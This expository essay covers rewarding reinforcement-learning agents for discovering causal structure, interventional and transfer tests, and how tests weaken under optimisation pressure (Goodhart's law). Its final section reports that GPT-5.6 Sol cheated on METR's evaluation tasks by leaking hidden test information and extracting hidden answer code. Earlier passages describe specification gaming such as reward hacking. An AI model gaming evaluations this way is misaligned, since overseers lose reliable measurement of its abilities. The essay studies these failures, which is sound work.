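# Interventional and transfer tests as evidence that an agent has found real structure

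## Rewarding an agent for discovering how its world works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less.

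*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) describes a toy problem in which a dog in a Scottish house wants a walk. The dog can see the current weather and a barometer. At each turn it can wait, press a button that sets the barometer to "high", go out in a coat, or go out without one. It earns 8 points for a sunny walk without a coat and 4 for a wet walk in a coat. It loses 8 points for wearing a coat in the sun or going without one in the wet, and 1 point for each turn spent indoors.

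*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the designer's job as translating an abstract goal into quantities. This is easy for a dog's walk but much harder when the goal is to find out how an unfamiliar system works, since nobody can list in advance the findings that deserve points. Even a well-chosen task reward may teach the agent very little. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes rewards so rare that the agent has no signal to follow, and deceptive rewards that lead it to a mediocre policy and keep it there.

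One response is to reward discovery directly. The designer computes an intrinsic reward from what the agent learns or causes, without reference to success at an assigned task. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, further restricts the computation to what the agent observes during its lifetime, which excludes hidden properties of the environment. On that definition, a bonus for guessing the true air pressure behind the dog's barometer would not count as intrinsic, because checking the guess requires the true pressure, which is hidden from the agent. The idea has a precedent in animal psychology, where Harlow observed in 1950 that monkeys worked at puzzles with no outside inducement. Designers can use an intrinsic reward alone or add it to a task reward in a weighted sum.

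### Prediction and code length

It is natural to reward an agent for improving its world model, a learned model that infers the state of the environment from observations and predicts how that state will change given the agent's actions. The agent can use this model to practise in simulated episodes before it acts, so errors in the model lead to errors in behaviour.

To reward improvement, a designer needs a score for predictions, and the usual choice is log-loss. If a model gave probability p to the actual outcome, its loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is near zero for a confident correct forecast, one bit for a 50% forecast, and large for a confident wrong one.

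In the simplest version of Ashton's problem, the pressure is equally likely to be high or low each day, and the dog's barometer shows it correctly nine times in ten. Sun follows high pressure nine times in ten, and rain follows low pressure just as often. After a high reading, the chance of sun is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A forecaster who gives sun that probability loses 0.29 bits when the sun comes out and 2.47 bits when it rains, an average of 0.68 bits a day. Without the barometer, the best forecast is a probability of one half, which loses an average of one bit a day.

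Those bits also measure the size of a compressed file. Suppose someone wants to send a thousand days of weather to a friend who already has the barometer readings and the same forecasting model. With arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, the sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first day, keeps the piece that matches the actual weather, divides that piece for the second day, and so on. The width w of the last piece is the product of the probabilities the model gave to what happened, and specifying a number inside that piece takes about −log₂ w bits. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is the total log-loss. The thousand days take about 680 bits, compared with 1,000 for a sender without the barometer.

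So improving a model's predictions amounts to improving its compression. The expected length of the code exceeds the expected log-loss by at most two bits for the whole sequence. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) restates this textbook bound. Proposals to reward compression progress, the fall in the number of bits a model needs as it learns, therefore belong with proposals to reward prediction.

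Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, applied the equivalence between prediction and compression to large language models. Chinchilla 70B, which was trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. But the receiver also needs the model to decompress the data. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the figure rose to 1,408.9% once Delétang and colleagues counted the parameters at two bytes each. Another method, which is more favorable to large networks, counts the size of the training program and the model's losses during training instead of the parameters. Anyone who rewards an agent for compression has to choose which of these measures to use.

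### Observing and intervening

A low log-loss shows that a model fits the data it was scored on, but not that it would still predict well if someone intervened on the system that produced the data.

Everyone knows that pushing a barometer's needle to "high" will not bring out the sun. Deleu (2025), in *Generative Flow Networks*, uses this case to separate two operations that look alike on paper. Observing means learning that a variable has some value. Intervening means setting the variable to that value from outside, which the notation do(X = x) marks. In Ashton's version,

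P(sun | reading = high) = 0.82, whereas P(sun | do(reading = high)) = 0.5.

The second number is simply the ordinary chance of sun, since the hand on the needle has cut the reading loose from the pressure.

Two models can fit the daily records equally well. In one, the weather comes first and the barometer responds, agreeing with it 82% of the time. In the other, the barometer comes first and the weather follows, again with 82% agreement. Both models assign the same probability to every pair of weather and reading, so both have a log-loss of 1.68 bits a day for the pair. They also have the same number of parameters. No amount of passive records will therefore favour the correct, weather-first model over the wrong one. If the needle is forced to "high", however, their predictions differ. The weather-first model still gives sun a probability of one half and loses one bit a day. The barometer-first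 model gives sun a probability of 0.82, but it rains on half of these days, so the model loses 1.38 bits a day on average, more than it would by guessing at even odds.

Deleu shows that, in general, observational data can only narrow the possible causal graphs to a set that imply the same statistical independencies, however much data there is, unless the analyst adds assumptions about the form of the equations. Interventions can rule out more of these graphs.

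The standard way to write down what an intervention does is a structural causal model: a directed graph of variables, with an equation that gives each variable from its direct causes and some random noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the equations with a gas grill, leaving out the noise:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
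- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected, the igniter pressed, the meat on and the knob at 3, the meat comes out at 3, well done. Intervening on the flame means replacing its equation with Flame = 1 and leaving the other equations alone. In the kitchen, this might mean using kerosene and a match. The meat is now rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because changes travel only from causes to effects. Likewise, the barometer's ordinary equation copies the pressure, with an error one time in ten. Pressing the button replaces that equation with "reading = high" and leaves the equation for the weather, which does not contain the reading, as it was.

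A reinforcement learner can make the barometer mistake even though its actions are interventions. Ashton tested two standard algorithms on the version of the problem where the dog cannot see the pressure. In all ten training runs, A2C, which learns only from the policy it is currently following, found the best strategy, which is to wait for a high reading and then go out without a coat. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, ended all ten of its runs with a dog that presses the button whenever the reading is low and then goes out without a coat.

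Half the time the first reading is high, and the walk is worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 points on average. Otherwise, the dog loses a point by pressing the button, then walks out into weather that is equally likely to be good or bad, so the walk is worth nothing on average. This strategy should therefore average 2.06 points. Ashton measured 2.05, compared with 4.15 for the dogs that waited. Ashton suspects the error arises because the store of experience holds the reading but not the earlier button press, so natural high readings get mixed with those the button produced. That explanation is a conjecture, and two algorithms on one toy problem cannot settle which methods are prone to the error. But the results do show that an agent can intervene thousands of times and still act as if changing the barometer reading changed the weather.

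Annabi (2022), in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Causal World Models*, tried rewarding an agent for interventions that help it learn about causes. The agent moves about a grid where entering a healing area turns it green, and being green raises its health. Its world model holds a probability for each possible causal link. One form of the reward favours courses of action expected to change those probabilities a lot, and the other favours those expected to make them less ambiguous. Over 100 random seeds, both forms led the agent to the link from colour to health in about ten episodes, while random movement also led to it but took longer. Annabi made the task easier by giving the agent the state already divided into the right variables. He also points out that an agent can set only some of the variables in its world, so even with more training, its interventions may not be enough to tell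 all the candidate structures apart.

### Carrying knowledge to new cases

Annabi's other reason for wanting a causal world model is transfer, which means using what an agent learned in some tasks or environments in others where it did not train. A structural causal model has a separate equation for each mechanism, so one can change while the others stay the same. Suppose the dog moves to a house with a faulty barometer. The equation for the barometer's reading changes, but the link between pressure and weather still holds, so an agent with the right model has only one equation to relearn, while an agent that knows only that high readings go with sun can no longer use what it knew. The argument assumes that new environments differ from old ones in a few mechanisms at a time. Annabi takes that assumption from earlier work, and his experiment did not test the agent in a changed world.

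The compression results show that a model can fit one kind of data well and fail on another. Delétang and colleagues also trained a small network of 3.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text alone. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 17.0% of its size, better than the general-purpose compressor gzip, but on photographs its output was more than twice the size of the input. No one could have predicted this failure from the Wikipedia score, and Chinchilla, also trained mainly on text, did well on the same photographs. Still, Chinchilla was only predicting passive data. Nobody changed a pixel to see what else would change, so a model can pass this kind of transfer test without being tested on interventions.

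### When the reward comes apart from the discovery

Specification gaming, or gaming for short, means earning a reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The dog that presses the barometer has mistaken a predictor for a cause, but it is not gaming, because it loses points by pressing. The same press would be gaming if the dog's owner rewarded it for high readings as a stand-in for fine weather.

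Belikov gives the example of empowerment, an intrinsic reward. Empowerment is the largest mutual information an agent can create between its actions and their later outcomes, or roughly how many distinguishable results it can reliably bring about. A designer might reward it in the hope that the agent will learn to master its surroundings. But a step in one of four directions on an open grid gives two bits of empowerment, while a switch that the agent can put into any of sixteen positions gives four. The agent can stay at the switch forever, collecting the reward and learning nothing more. Belikov holds that every information-based reward has some version of this problem and that changing the agent alone probably won't fix it. He would rather change the environment, for instance by making actions use up energy. His article is a tutorial and research agenda, so he supports the claim with worked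 cases rather than a survey of trained agents.

An agent that chooses its own experience can game a reward for predictive fit by choosing experience that is easy to predict. The barometer suggests a remedy. Two models with identical fit gave different predictions once someone forced the needle, so perhaps a designer should reward an agent for what it can change, for correctly predicting what happens when variables are set from outside, or for what it can carry over to new tasks. Good fit alone does not guarantee any of these. But the agent at the switch is also intervening, and it predicts the result of every flick, so it could earn some of these rewards too. The question is whether such rewards are harder to game than rewards for prediction and compression, or can just be gamed in different ways.

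## What counts as real structure

Whether a reward for discovery can be gamed depends on what the agent was supposed to discover. "Real structure" could mean a pattern that shortens the description of the data, a relation that someone can use to change outcomes, a mechanism that stays the same across environments, or the true causal graph with its equations. These definitions are listed roughly from least to most demanding.

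### Patterns that shorten a description

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) considers black-and-white pictures of 900 dots, each made by a program that prints a set of black bars and adds random noise. Listing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the bars are mostly intact, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer. With 1% of the dots flipped, an ideal code needs about 73 bits for the exceptions. With 25% flipped it needs about 730, and with half flipped it needs all 900, so describing the bars doesn't shorten the message. For Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

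This standard excludes pure noise but admits much else. The link between the dog's barometer and the weather passes, and it passes equally well in a model in which the barometer causes the weather. Rival patterns can also both pass. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot using a simple pattern with many errors, and Brown, who uses a complicated pattern with few. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to say that either is wrong.

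McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, argues that no available criterion sorts real patterns from spurious ones, so if any pattern is real, all are. Any dataset E(x) equals A(x) + R(x) for any pattern A, provided that the remainder R counts as noise. Scientists use this freedom. Oceanographers find three patterns in one set of sea-surface heights: a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation; a difference of some 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka, due to uneven mass inside the Earth; and a difference of 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal, due to local factors such as tides, currents and winds. McAllister's conclusion seems too strong for judging an agent, since an arbitrary A with an equally arbitrary remainder doesn't help anyone predict the next measurement. But he is right that the patterns worth having differ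 widely in simplicity and in noise, so neither can be used to tell whether a pattern is real.

Describing one record is also different from describing its source. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that a list of coin tosses resists compression, but the process behind it is easy to model by tossing another coin. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. The learner must also keep the regularities that recur across datasets from the same system and discard patterns that appear by chance in one sample.

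### Relations that support manipulation

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking describes a physicist who was looking for free quarks by gradually changing the electric charge on a ball of niobium. When Hacking asked how this was done, the physicist said that they spray the ball with positrons to raise the charge and with electrons to lower it. Hacking decided that "if you can spray them then they are real". Iseda notes in *Did Hacking Convert?* that this became the slogan of entity realism. On this view, scientists have good reason to believe in the things they can use as tools, even if they doubt their theories about them.

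James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) applies a related idea to relations. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists the conditions that Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock place on an intervention:

- It alone determines the value of X, so the usual causes of X no longer matter.
- It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Giving patients a pill breaks this condition if the mere fact of treatment makes them feel better.
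- It does not itself result from anything that affects Y by another route. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting the barometer breaks this condition, and may find that the reading still goes with the weather.
- It leaves the other causes of Y as they were.

A reinforcement learner easily breaks the third condition because its policy chooses actions based on what it observes. These actions are interventions in the everyday sense, but the resulting correlations can still be misleading. Choosing some actions at random avoids this problem.

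The manipulation standard admits the link from pressure to weather and excludes the link from barometer reading to weather. The oldest of several objections to it is that it is circular, since manipulating X means causing X to change. Woodward accepts that he has not reduced causation to anything simpler. He replies that an experimenter needs to know how the intervention relates to X and to the other causes of Y, but need not already know whether X causes Y. The account is also not empty, because it implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause the plant's death, which theories that require a transfer of energy or momentum rule out.

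Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, describe how interventional tests can become circular. Suppose Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if he sets B to 5, the distribution of A will not change. Omar does something that fixes B at 5, but A now always equals 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well and asks him to try again. When he finds an action that fixes B without changing the distribution of A, she says her prediction was right. But she accepts an action as "setting B" only if it leaves the distribution of A unchanged, so no result could have counted against her. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if interventions are identified this way, every causal model that fits the passive data passes every interventional test. To avoid this, someone has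 to decide which real actions count as which interventions without consulting the model's predictions.

Another objection is that the criterion ties causation to human powers. Nobody can move continental plates to test whether friction between them causes earthquakes. Peter Menzies and Huw Price, who defined causes as means available to a free agent, replied that seismologists can manipulate artificial models of the plates. But a small model may leave out processes that matter at full scale, so the reply works only if the model already shares the causes of the real system. Woodward avoids the problem by defining interventions without reference to humans. A natural event can be an intervention if it meets the conditions, and an intervention need not be physically possible. Perhaps nothing could move the Moon without also affecting the tides by some other route, but we can still use Newtonian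 theory to work out how the tides would change if something did.

Even so, interventional tests do not cover every case. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of interventions, holds that causality disappears from a model of the whole universe because nothing outside it is left to intervene. Entity realism covers even fewer cases. *Extragalactic Reality Revisited* argues that two versions other than Hacking's, by Nancy Cartwright and Anjan Chakravartty, rule out realism about black holes. Entity realism may also count too many things as real. Physicists can manipulate "holes" in a semiconductor, which behave like positively charged particles, although a hole is just a place where an electron is missing.

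Cartwright objects that Woodward's account confuses causation with one way of testing for it and lets that one criterion override all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that purely observational data can also support a causal claim, but that the claim they support is about what would happen under an intervention. It concedes that the account has a single criterion and asks for a clear case in which another criterion gives a better verdict.

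Woodward's later paper *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism* (2015) defends the interventionist account as a contribution to method rather than a theory of what causation ultimately is. That modest reading is enough for scoring an agent's discoveries, and under it, cases like black holes and the whole universe matter less.

### Stable mechanisms and complete models

A relation that supports manipulation in one environment can fail in another. For example, the link from pressure to barometer reading fails when an agent moves to a house with a faulty barometer. The invariance standard counts a relation as real structure only if it still holds after such a move, as the link from pressure to weather does. Pearl took the underlying idea, that causal mechanisms are autonomous, from econometrics. How much the standard excludes depends on which environments someone tests, since both links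 would fail on a planet without an atmosphere.

The most demanding standard is the true graph with the true equations. It can reveal causes that a simple manipulation misses. Suppose a dial warms a room directly but also opens a vent that cools it:

- Vent = b × Dial
- Temperature = a × Dial + c × Vent

If a = −bc, the two effects cancel and turning the dial does not change the temperature. The direct effect appears only when someone turns the dial while holding the vent fixed. An agent that reported "the dial has no effect" would be right about the total effect but would have missed two causal arrows.

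But this standard excludes most of what people call knowledge. As Dennett notes, engineers use Newtonian mechanics for most calculations, although Einstein's is more accurate. An agent that worked out Newton's laws for itself would have the wrong equations. It therefore makes sense to score mechanism recovery separately from prediction. Mechanism recovery is the agreement between the graph and equations an agent states and the true ones. A less demanding, workable definition of "real structure" is a regularity of the target world that holds when someone sets variables from outside and in cases the agent has not met. The target world is the system the discovery is about, which may differ from the simulator in which the agent is tested.

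### Four hard cases

The first case is a lookup table of every experiment run so far. A panel has ten switches and a lamp that lights only when switches 3 and 7 are both on. An agent has tried 600 of the 1,024 settings and stored the results. Every entry is a true statement about an intervention, but the table has no entries for the other 424 settings. It also isn't compact. Dennett makes this point with pictures made of 900 dots. A system that can name every possible picture needs names 900 bits long, so calling one of them "F" doesn't really compress it. A full table for the panel takes 1,024 bits, and an eleventh switch doubles that, while specifying the right pair of switches takes fewer than six bits in either case.

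If the agent completes the table, it will correctly predict every intervention on this panel, so the table will meet the manipulation standard. Only a test on a different panel or the demand for a short description, supposedly the weakest standard, can then distinguish the table from the rule.

Suppose a robot arm has learned that heavy blocks do not lift. This rule is short and reliable, and it still holds after interventions such as putting lead inside a light block. In the true equation, a block rises when the arm's upward force F exceeds the block's weight mg. The rule treats F and g as fixed, so it is real structure for this arm on Earth but fails for a stronger arm or for the same arm on the Moon.

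Coarse rules have a special weakness, because people can set a coarse variable in different ways and get different effects. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example with four quantities, in which X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂. One experimenter changes the average of the Xs through X₁ and the average of the Ys through Y₁, and concludes that the X average influences the Y average. Another uses X₂ and Y₂, and concludes that the Y average influences the X average. In an example from *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), setting a badly chosen coarse variable to 1 makes the probability of an effect either 0.8 or 0, depending on a detail that the variable leaves out. The block rule has the same problem if "heavy" sometimes means "contains lead" and sometimes means "too wide for the gripper".

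A regularity that the agent built itself can pass every standard. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car's gas pedal. Pressing it makes the car move, although that relation did not exist until engineers created it. Similarly, if an agent ties a string from a lever to a bell, the lever will ring the bell whatever anyone thinks about it. This answers a worry described in *Extracting Ontological Commitments from Experimental Practice* (Ruyant, 2025), that most accounts of artefacts make them depend on minds or language, and so not fully real. A better objection is that the agent has not found out how its world already worked. The line between discovering a regularity and building one is not always sharp, since laboratory scientists also build devices that create the phenomena they study. Hacking wrote in 1992, in a passage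 that Iseda quotes, of a "tailor-made fit between our ideas, our apparatus, and our observations". The agent with the bell might also have learned that taut strings transmit a pull, which was true before it tied anything.

The last case is a law that holds only in a simulator. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid changes according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. With two, it stays as it is; with three, it turns on; otherwise it turns off. Under this rule, a five-cell shape called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. Dennett treats gliders as real patterns because predicting where one will go is far quicker than computing every cell. An agent that learned the rule would know the exact law of its world. But if that world was supposed to stand in for a physical system, the agent might have learned nothing about that system, and no further experiment inside the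 simulator alone would show this.

These verdicts depend on details that the word "real" leaves out. A claim precise enough to test has roughly this form:

In target world W, under background conditions B, P(Y | do(X = x)) = f(x, Y) for every x in the range R.

Changing W makes the simulator's law false, and changing B, by swapping the arm or the planet, makes the block rule false. Widening R from the settings already tried to all 1,024 shows that the table is unfinished. The words "for every x" matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Y equals 3 if and only if X equals 1.5. Someone who happened to observe X at 1.5 might claim that keeping X between 1 and 3 makes Y equal 3, but almost every intervention in that range would prove them wrong. A claim of real structure also needs a list of the actions that count as setting X, a requirement added by Jørgensen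 and colleagues.

### Found and supplied structure

An agent can be right about a claim of this form and still deserve little credit if somebody else chose X and Y, because the choice of variables can determine whether there is anything to find. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) gives the example of a forest fire, where oxygen cannot be a cause if the model has no variable for it or treats it only as an outside condition. *Discovering Agents* (2022) gives a procedure for using causal experiments to identify which parts of a system are agents. The variables must be chosen before the procedure starts, and a coarser or finer choice may change whether it detects an agent.

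A designer can supply part of the causal structure that an agent is meant to find. Three variables allow 25 causal graphs without loops, so identifying the right one takes about 4.6 bits. If the designer also supplies the order in which the variables can affect each other, only eight graphs remain, and identifying the right one takes three bits. Neither figure includes the work of picking out the three variables from raw camera images. Annabi's agent, which found the link from colour to health, did not have to do this work.

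Designers can supply structure by labeling blocks "heavy" and "light" in advance, or through their choice of tasks. If fifty training tasks differ only in the weight of the blocks, an agent that learns to sort the tasks by weight has recovered the one thing its designers varied. But structure doesn't have to come from a person. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* presents a method that constructs coarse causal variables from detailed data without an expert's definitions.

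Every causal claim requires a choice of variables, but that doesn't mean the agent supplies all the structure. *Causes and Explanations* calls the choice of model ultimately subjective and partly dependent on its purpose, and Yiu and colleagues suggest that there may be no single causal structure independent of all agents. Even so, the choice of variables determines which questions an agent can ask, while the answers still depend on the world. Once a model includes oxygen, for example, its designer can't choose whether the forest burns without it. Some choices are also worse than others. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) defends guidelines for choosing variables by showing that bad choices lead to wrong predictions about interventions.

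Designers can check how much of the structure they supplied by taking some of it away. Suppose the robot arm no longer receives a "weight" variable, only camera images and the strain on its motors. If it can still predict, after one tug, which of two identical-looking blocks will lift, it has found something like weight for itself. If it can't, its earlier success depended on the variable the designers gave it.

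## How a test loses force when it becomes a reward

A test that is good evidence about agents that have never seen it can be almost useless as evidence about agents that were rewarded for passing it. This can happen even with the same questions and pass mark, because the rewarded agents have tried more ways to pass.

### What a pass is worth

A pass supports the claim that an agent has found real structure only if agents without that structure pass less often. The likelihood ratio measures how much less:

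LR = P(pass | structure) / P(pass | no structure)

If an agent is just as likely to pass a test whether or not it has found real structure (a likelihood ratio of 1), a pass is no evidence that it has. This follows from a principle Ian Hacking stated in 1965, that data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first than under the second.

The lamp on the ten-switch panel lights only when switches 3 and 7 are both on. An examiner sets the switches at random ten times, and each time the agent predicts whether the lamp will light. Three quarters of the settings leave it dark. An agent that knows only this, and always answers "off", gets all ten right with probability 0.75¹⁰, or roughly 5%. Suppose agents that know the rule get all ten right 90% of the time, because they occasionally misread a switch. They are then 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely to pass as the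 agent that always answers "off".

That ratio determines how far to shift an opinion, but the final opinion also depends on the starting one. If one agent in ten knows the rule, the odds before the test are 1 to 9. A pass multiplies them by 18, giving 2 to 1, or a probability of two thirds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism, a family of views on which statisticians should confine themselves to comparing hypotheses by objective likelihood ratios. A designer who has to decide whether to trust an agent also needs some estimate of the starting odds.

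### Fifty tries

Now suppose the designer rewards passes. Each agent tries 50 independent strategies, each on ten fresh settings, and keeps the best. An agent that doesn't know the rule fails with all 50 with probability 0.95⁵⁰, about 8%, so it passes about 92% of the time. Agents that know the rule almost always pass. The ratio of the two pass rates falls from 18 to about 1.1, and a pass raises the probability that an agent knows the rule from 10% to less than 11%.

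Error Statistics' *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) raises a similar problem for Hacking's principle: someone who keeps trying can easily find a rival hypothesis that fits the data much better. For example, after tossing a fair coin ten times, someone could propose that the coin was bound to land in exactly that order. The results have a probability of 1 under that hypothesis, but only 1 in 1,024 if the coin is fair. For the agents, we can correct for this by asking how probable it was that at least one of fifty strategies would pass, rather than the winning one in particular, but only if someone has counted the tries.

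Lowering the false-pass rate also helps. Before each question, the examiner could toss a coin to decide whether to use a setting that lights the lamp or one that leaves it dark. "Always off" then passes with probability 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. With that rate, 50 tries let through about 5% of the agents without structure, and the ratio is still about 20. If f is the false-pass rate, the number of tries after which 90% of them pass is

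N = ln 0.1 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 2.3 / f.

That comes to 45 tries at a rate of 5%, and about 2,300 at 0.1%.

We can call one test *harder to game* than another if an agent without the structure needs more search to pass it, whether we count the search in tries, computing time or money. By this measure the coin-toss version is about fifty times harder to game. Both versions are interventional, because the examiner sets the switches in each, so intervening doesn't guarantee a low false-pass rate. The rate also depends on which settings the examiner chooses. A test that everybody fails is impossible to game but useless, so we also have to require that agents with the structure pass reasonably often.

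Whether a reward leads an agent towards the structure also depends on how much work it takes to learn the rule honestly. On this panel, the agent can turn everything on, then switch off each switch in turn and see when the lamp goes out. That takes eleven settings, far fewer than 45 rounds of guessing. If learning a system's rule takes a year of experiments, even 2,300 guesses might be less work.

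### What the independence assumption hides

Fifty strategies usually provide fewer than fifty independent chances to pass. If they come in groups of five that always pass or fail together, they amount to ten tries. At a 5% pass rate per try, only 40% of the agents without structure pass, and the ratio is 2.5.

An average rate can also hide large differences. Suppose half the agents without structure have a 10% chance of passing on each try and the other half have no chance. The average is still 5%, but after 50 tries only about half have passed, and the ratio is 2. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found similar unevenness in correct answers when it drew 10,000 answers from a language model for each of a set of maths problems. On many problems, correct answers turned up only rarely. False passes may be just as uneven. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore drops the independence assumption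 and models the correlation between different generators of answers and between repeated calls to the same checker.

These departures from independence make a false pass less likely than the formula suggests. Training has the opposite effect because a learning algorithm repeats whatever nearly worked, so it can reach a false pass in far fewer than 2,300 tries, especially if the designer keeps reusing one test set.

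More search also cannot fix a faulty test. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies language models that keep writing programs until one passes its unit tests, which are short automatic checks of what a program does. Suppose 10% of the programs are correct, 90% of the correct ones pass and 5% of the wrong ones pass. The first program to pass is then correct with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two thirds, however many tries it took. A pass remains equally strong evidence because each try is a new program that might be correct. But an agent that doesn't know the lamp's rule still doesn't know it after trying fifty strategies, so the more strategies it tries, the weaker a pass becomes as evidence that it knows the rule.

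Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of tries was often below ten, once they counted the harm done by wrong programs that pass the tests. On two standard sets of programming problems, weaker models produced more of these false passes, so no amount of resampling could make them match a sufficiently strong model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* replicated the link between a model's accuracy and its false-pass rate on three sets of problems. Designers therefore can't assume that a false-pass rate measured on one agent holds for another.

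### The four forms of Goodhart's law

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. Here the goal is for the agent to find real structure, and the measure is its test score.

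The **regressional** form occurs when the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get some tall players who aren't very good. If understanding and luck are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, agents that score four points above the mean have, on average, only two points of extra understanding. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact measure has this problem. It is also the mildest form, since a designer who knows the size of the noise can correct for it. Interventional tests are noisy too, and asking more questions reduces the noise.

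In the **extremal** case, selection pushes the system into a range where the old relationship fails. The formula may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve, or the system may work differently in that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was designed for. Interventions can help, because an experimenter with a wind tunnel can produce speeds that rarely occur in nature, but they only protect up to the highest speed tested.

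In the **causal** case, acting on the system breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who raises grades by hand doesn't help students learn more. A company that builds many windmills where its model predicts strong wind may slow the wind. The dog that presses the barometer button makes the same kind of mistake.

Interventional tests are best suited to blocking this form. On passive records, the likelihood ratio between the weather-first and barometer-first models is always 1. Each day with the needle forced to "high" adds an average of 0.38 bits of evidence for the weather-first model over the barometer-first model. A ratio of 18 is about 4.2 bits, so eleven such days are enough to reach it on average.

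A designer can test the reward itself in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) discusses reward models, networks that learn to score a language model's answers. Suppose informative answers tend to be long and good. The reward model may then learn to favour length, and a language model trained against it will write longer answers that are no better. The designer can check for this by padding some answers without adding information and seeing whether their scores rise.

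In the **adversarial** form, another agent with its own goals manipulates the measure. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Interventional tests do not block this form. An agent rewarded for predicting the weather after someone forces the needle doesn't need to know anything about weather if it can edit the weather log. Preventing this requires securing the log, which no choice of intervention can do.

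*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that regressional effects don't seem to be what the original law was about. The first objection is partly right, since Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that adversarial agents do their damage through the other three forms, by exploiting noise, extremes or causal links. But the category is still worth keeping when designing rewards, because a test that blocks a causal mistake by an agent trying to predict well may not block the same error when an agent causes it on purpose.

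The damage depends on the size of the rare, large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. For example, if a thousand strategies have true merits between 0 and 10, and luck changes each score by a point, the top scorer will be a good strategy. But if one strategy contains a loophole worth a thousand points, it will score highest whatever its merit. An agent that searches through all the strategies will find that loophole, though a designer who tests only a few may never see it.

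### GPT-5.6 Sol

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reported that its results were unlikely to capture adversarial effects, because the models it studied were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately. It warned that later models might be strong enough to do so. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a case in which manipulation of the tests left it without a reliable measurement.

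METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than a hundred coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and calculates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR counts it as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run as an agent with the same basic software.

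The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, and METR drops them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

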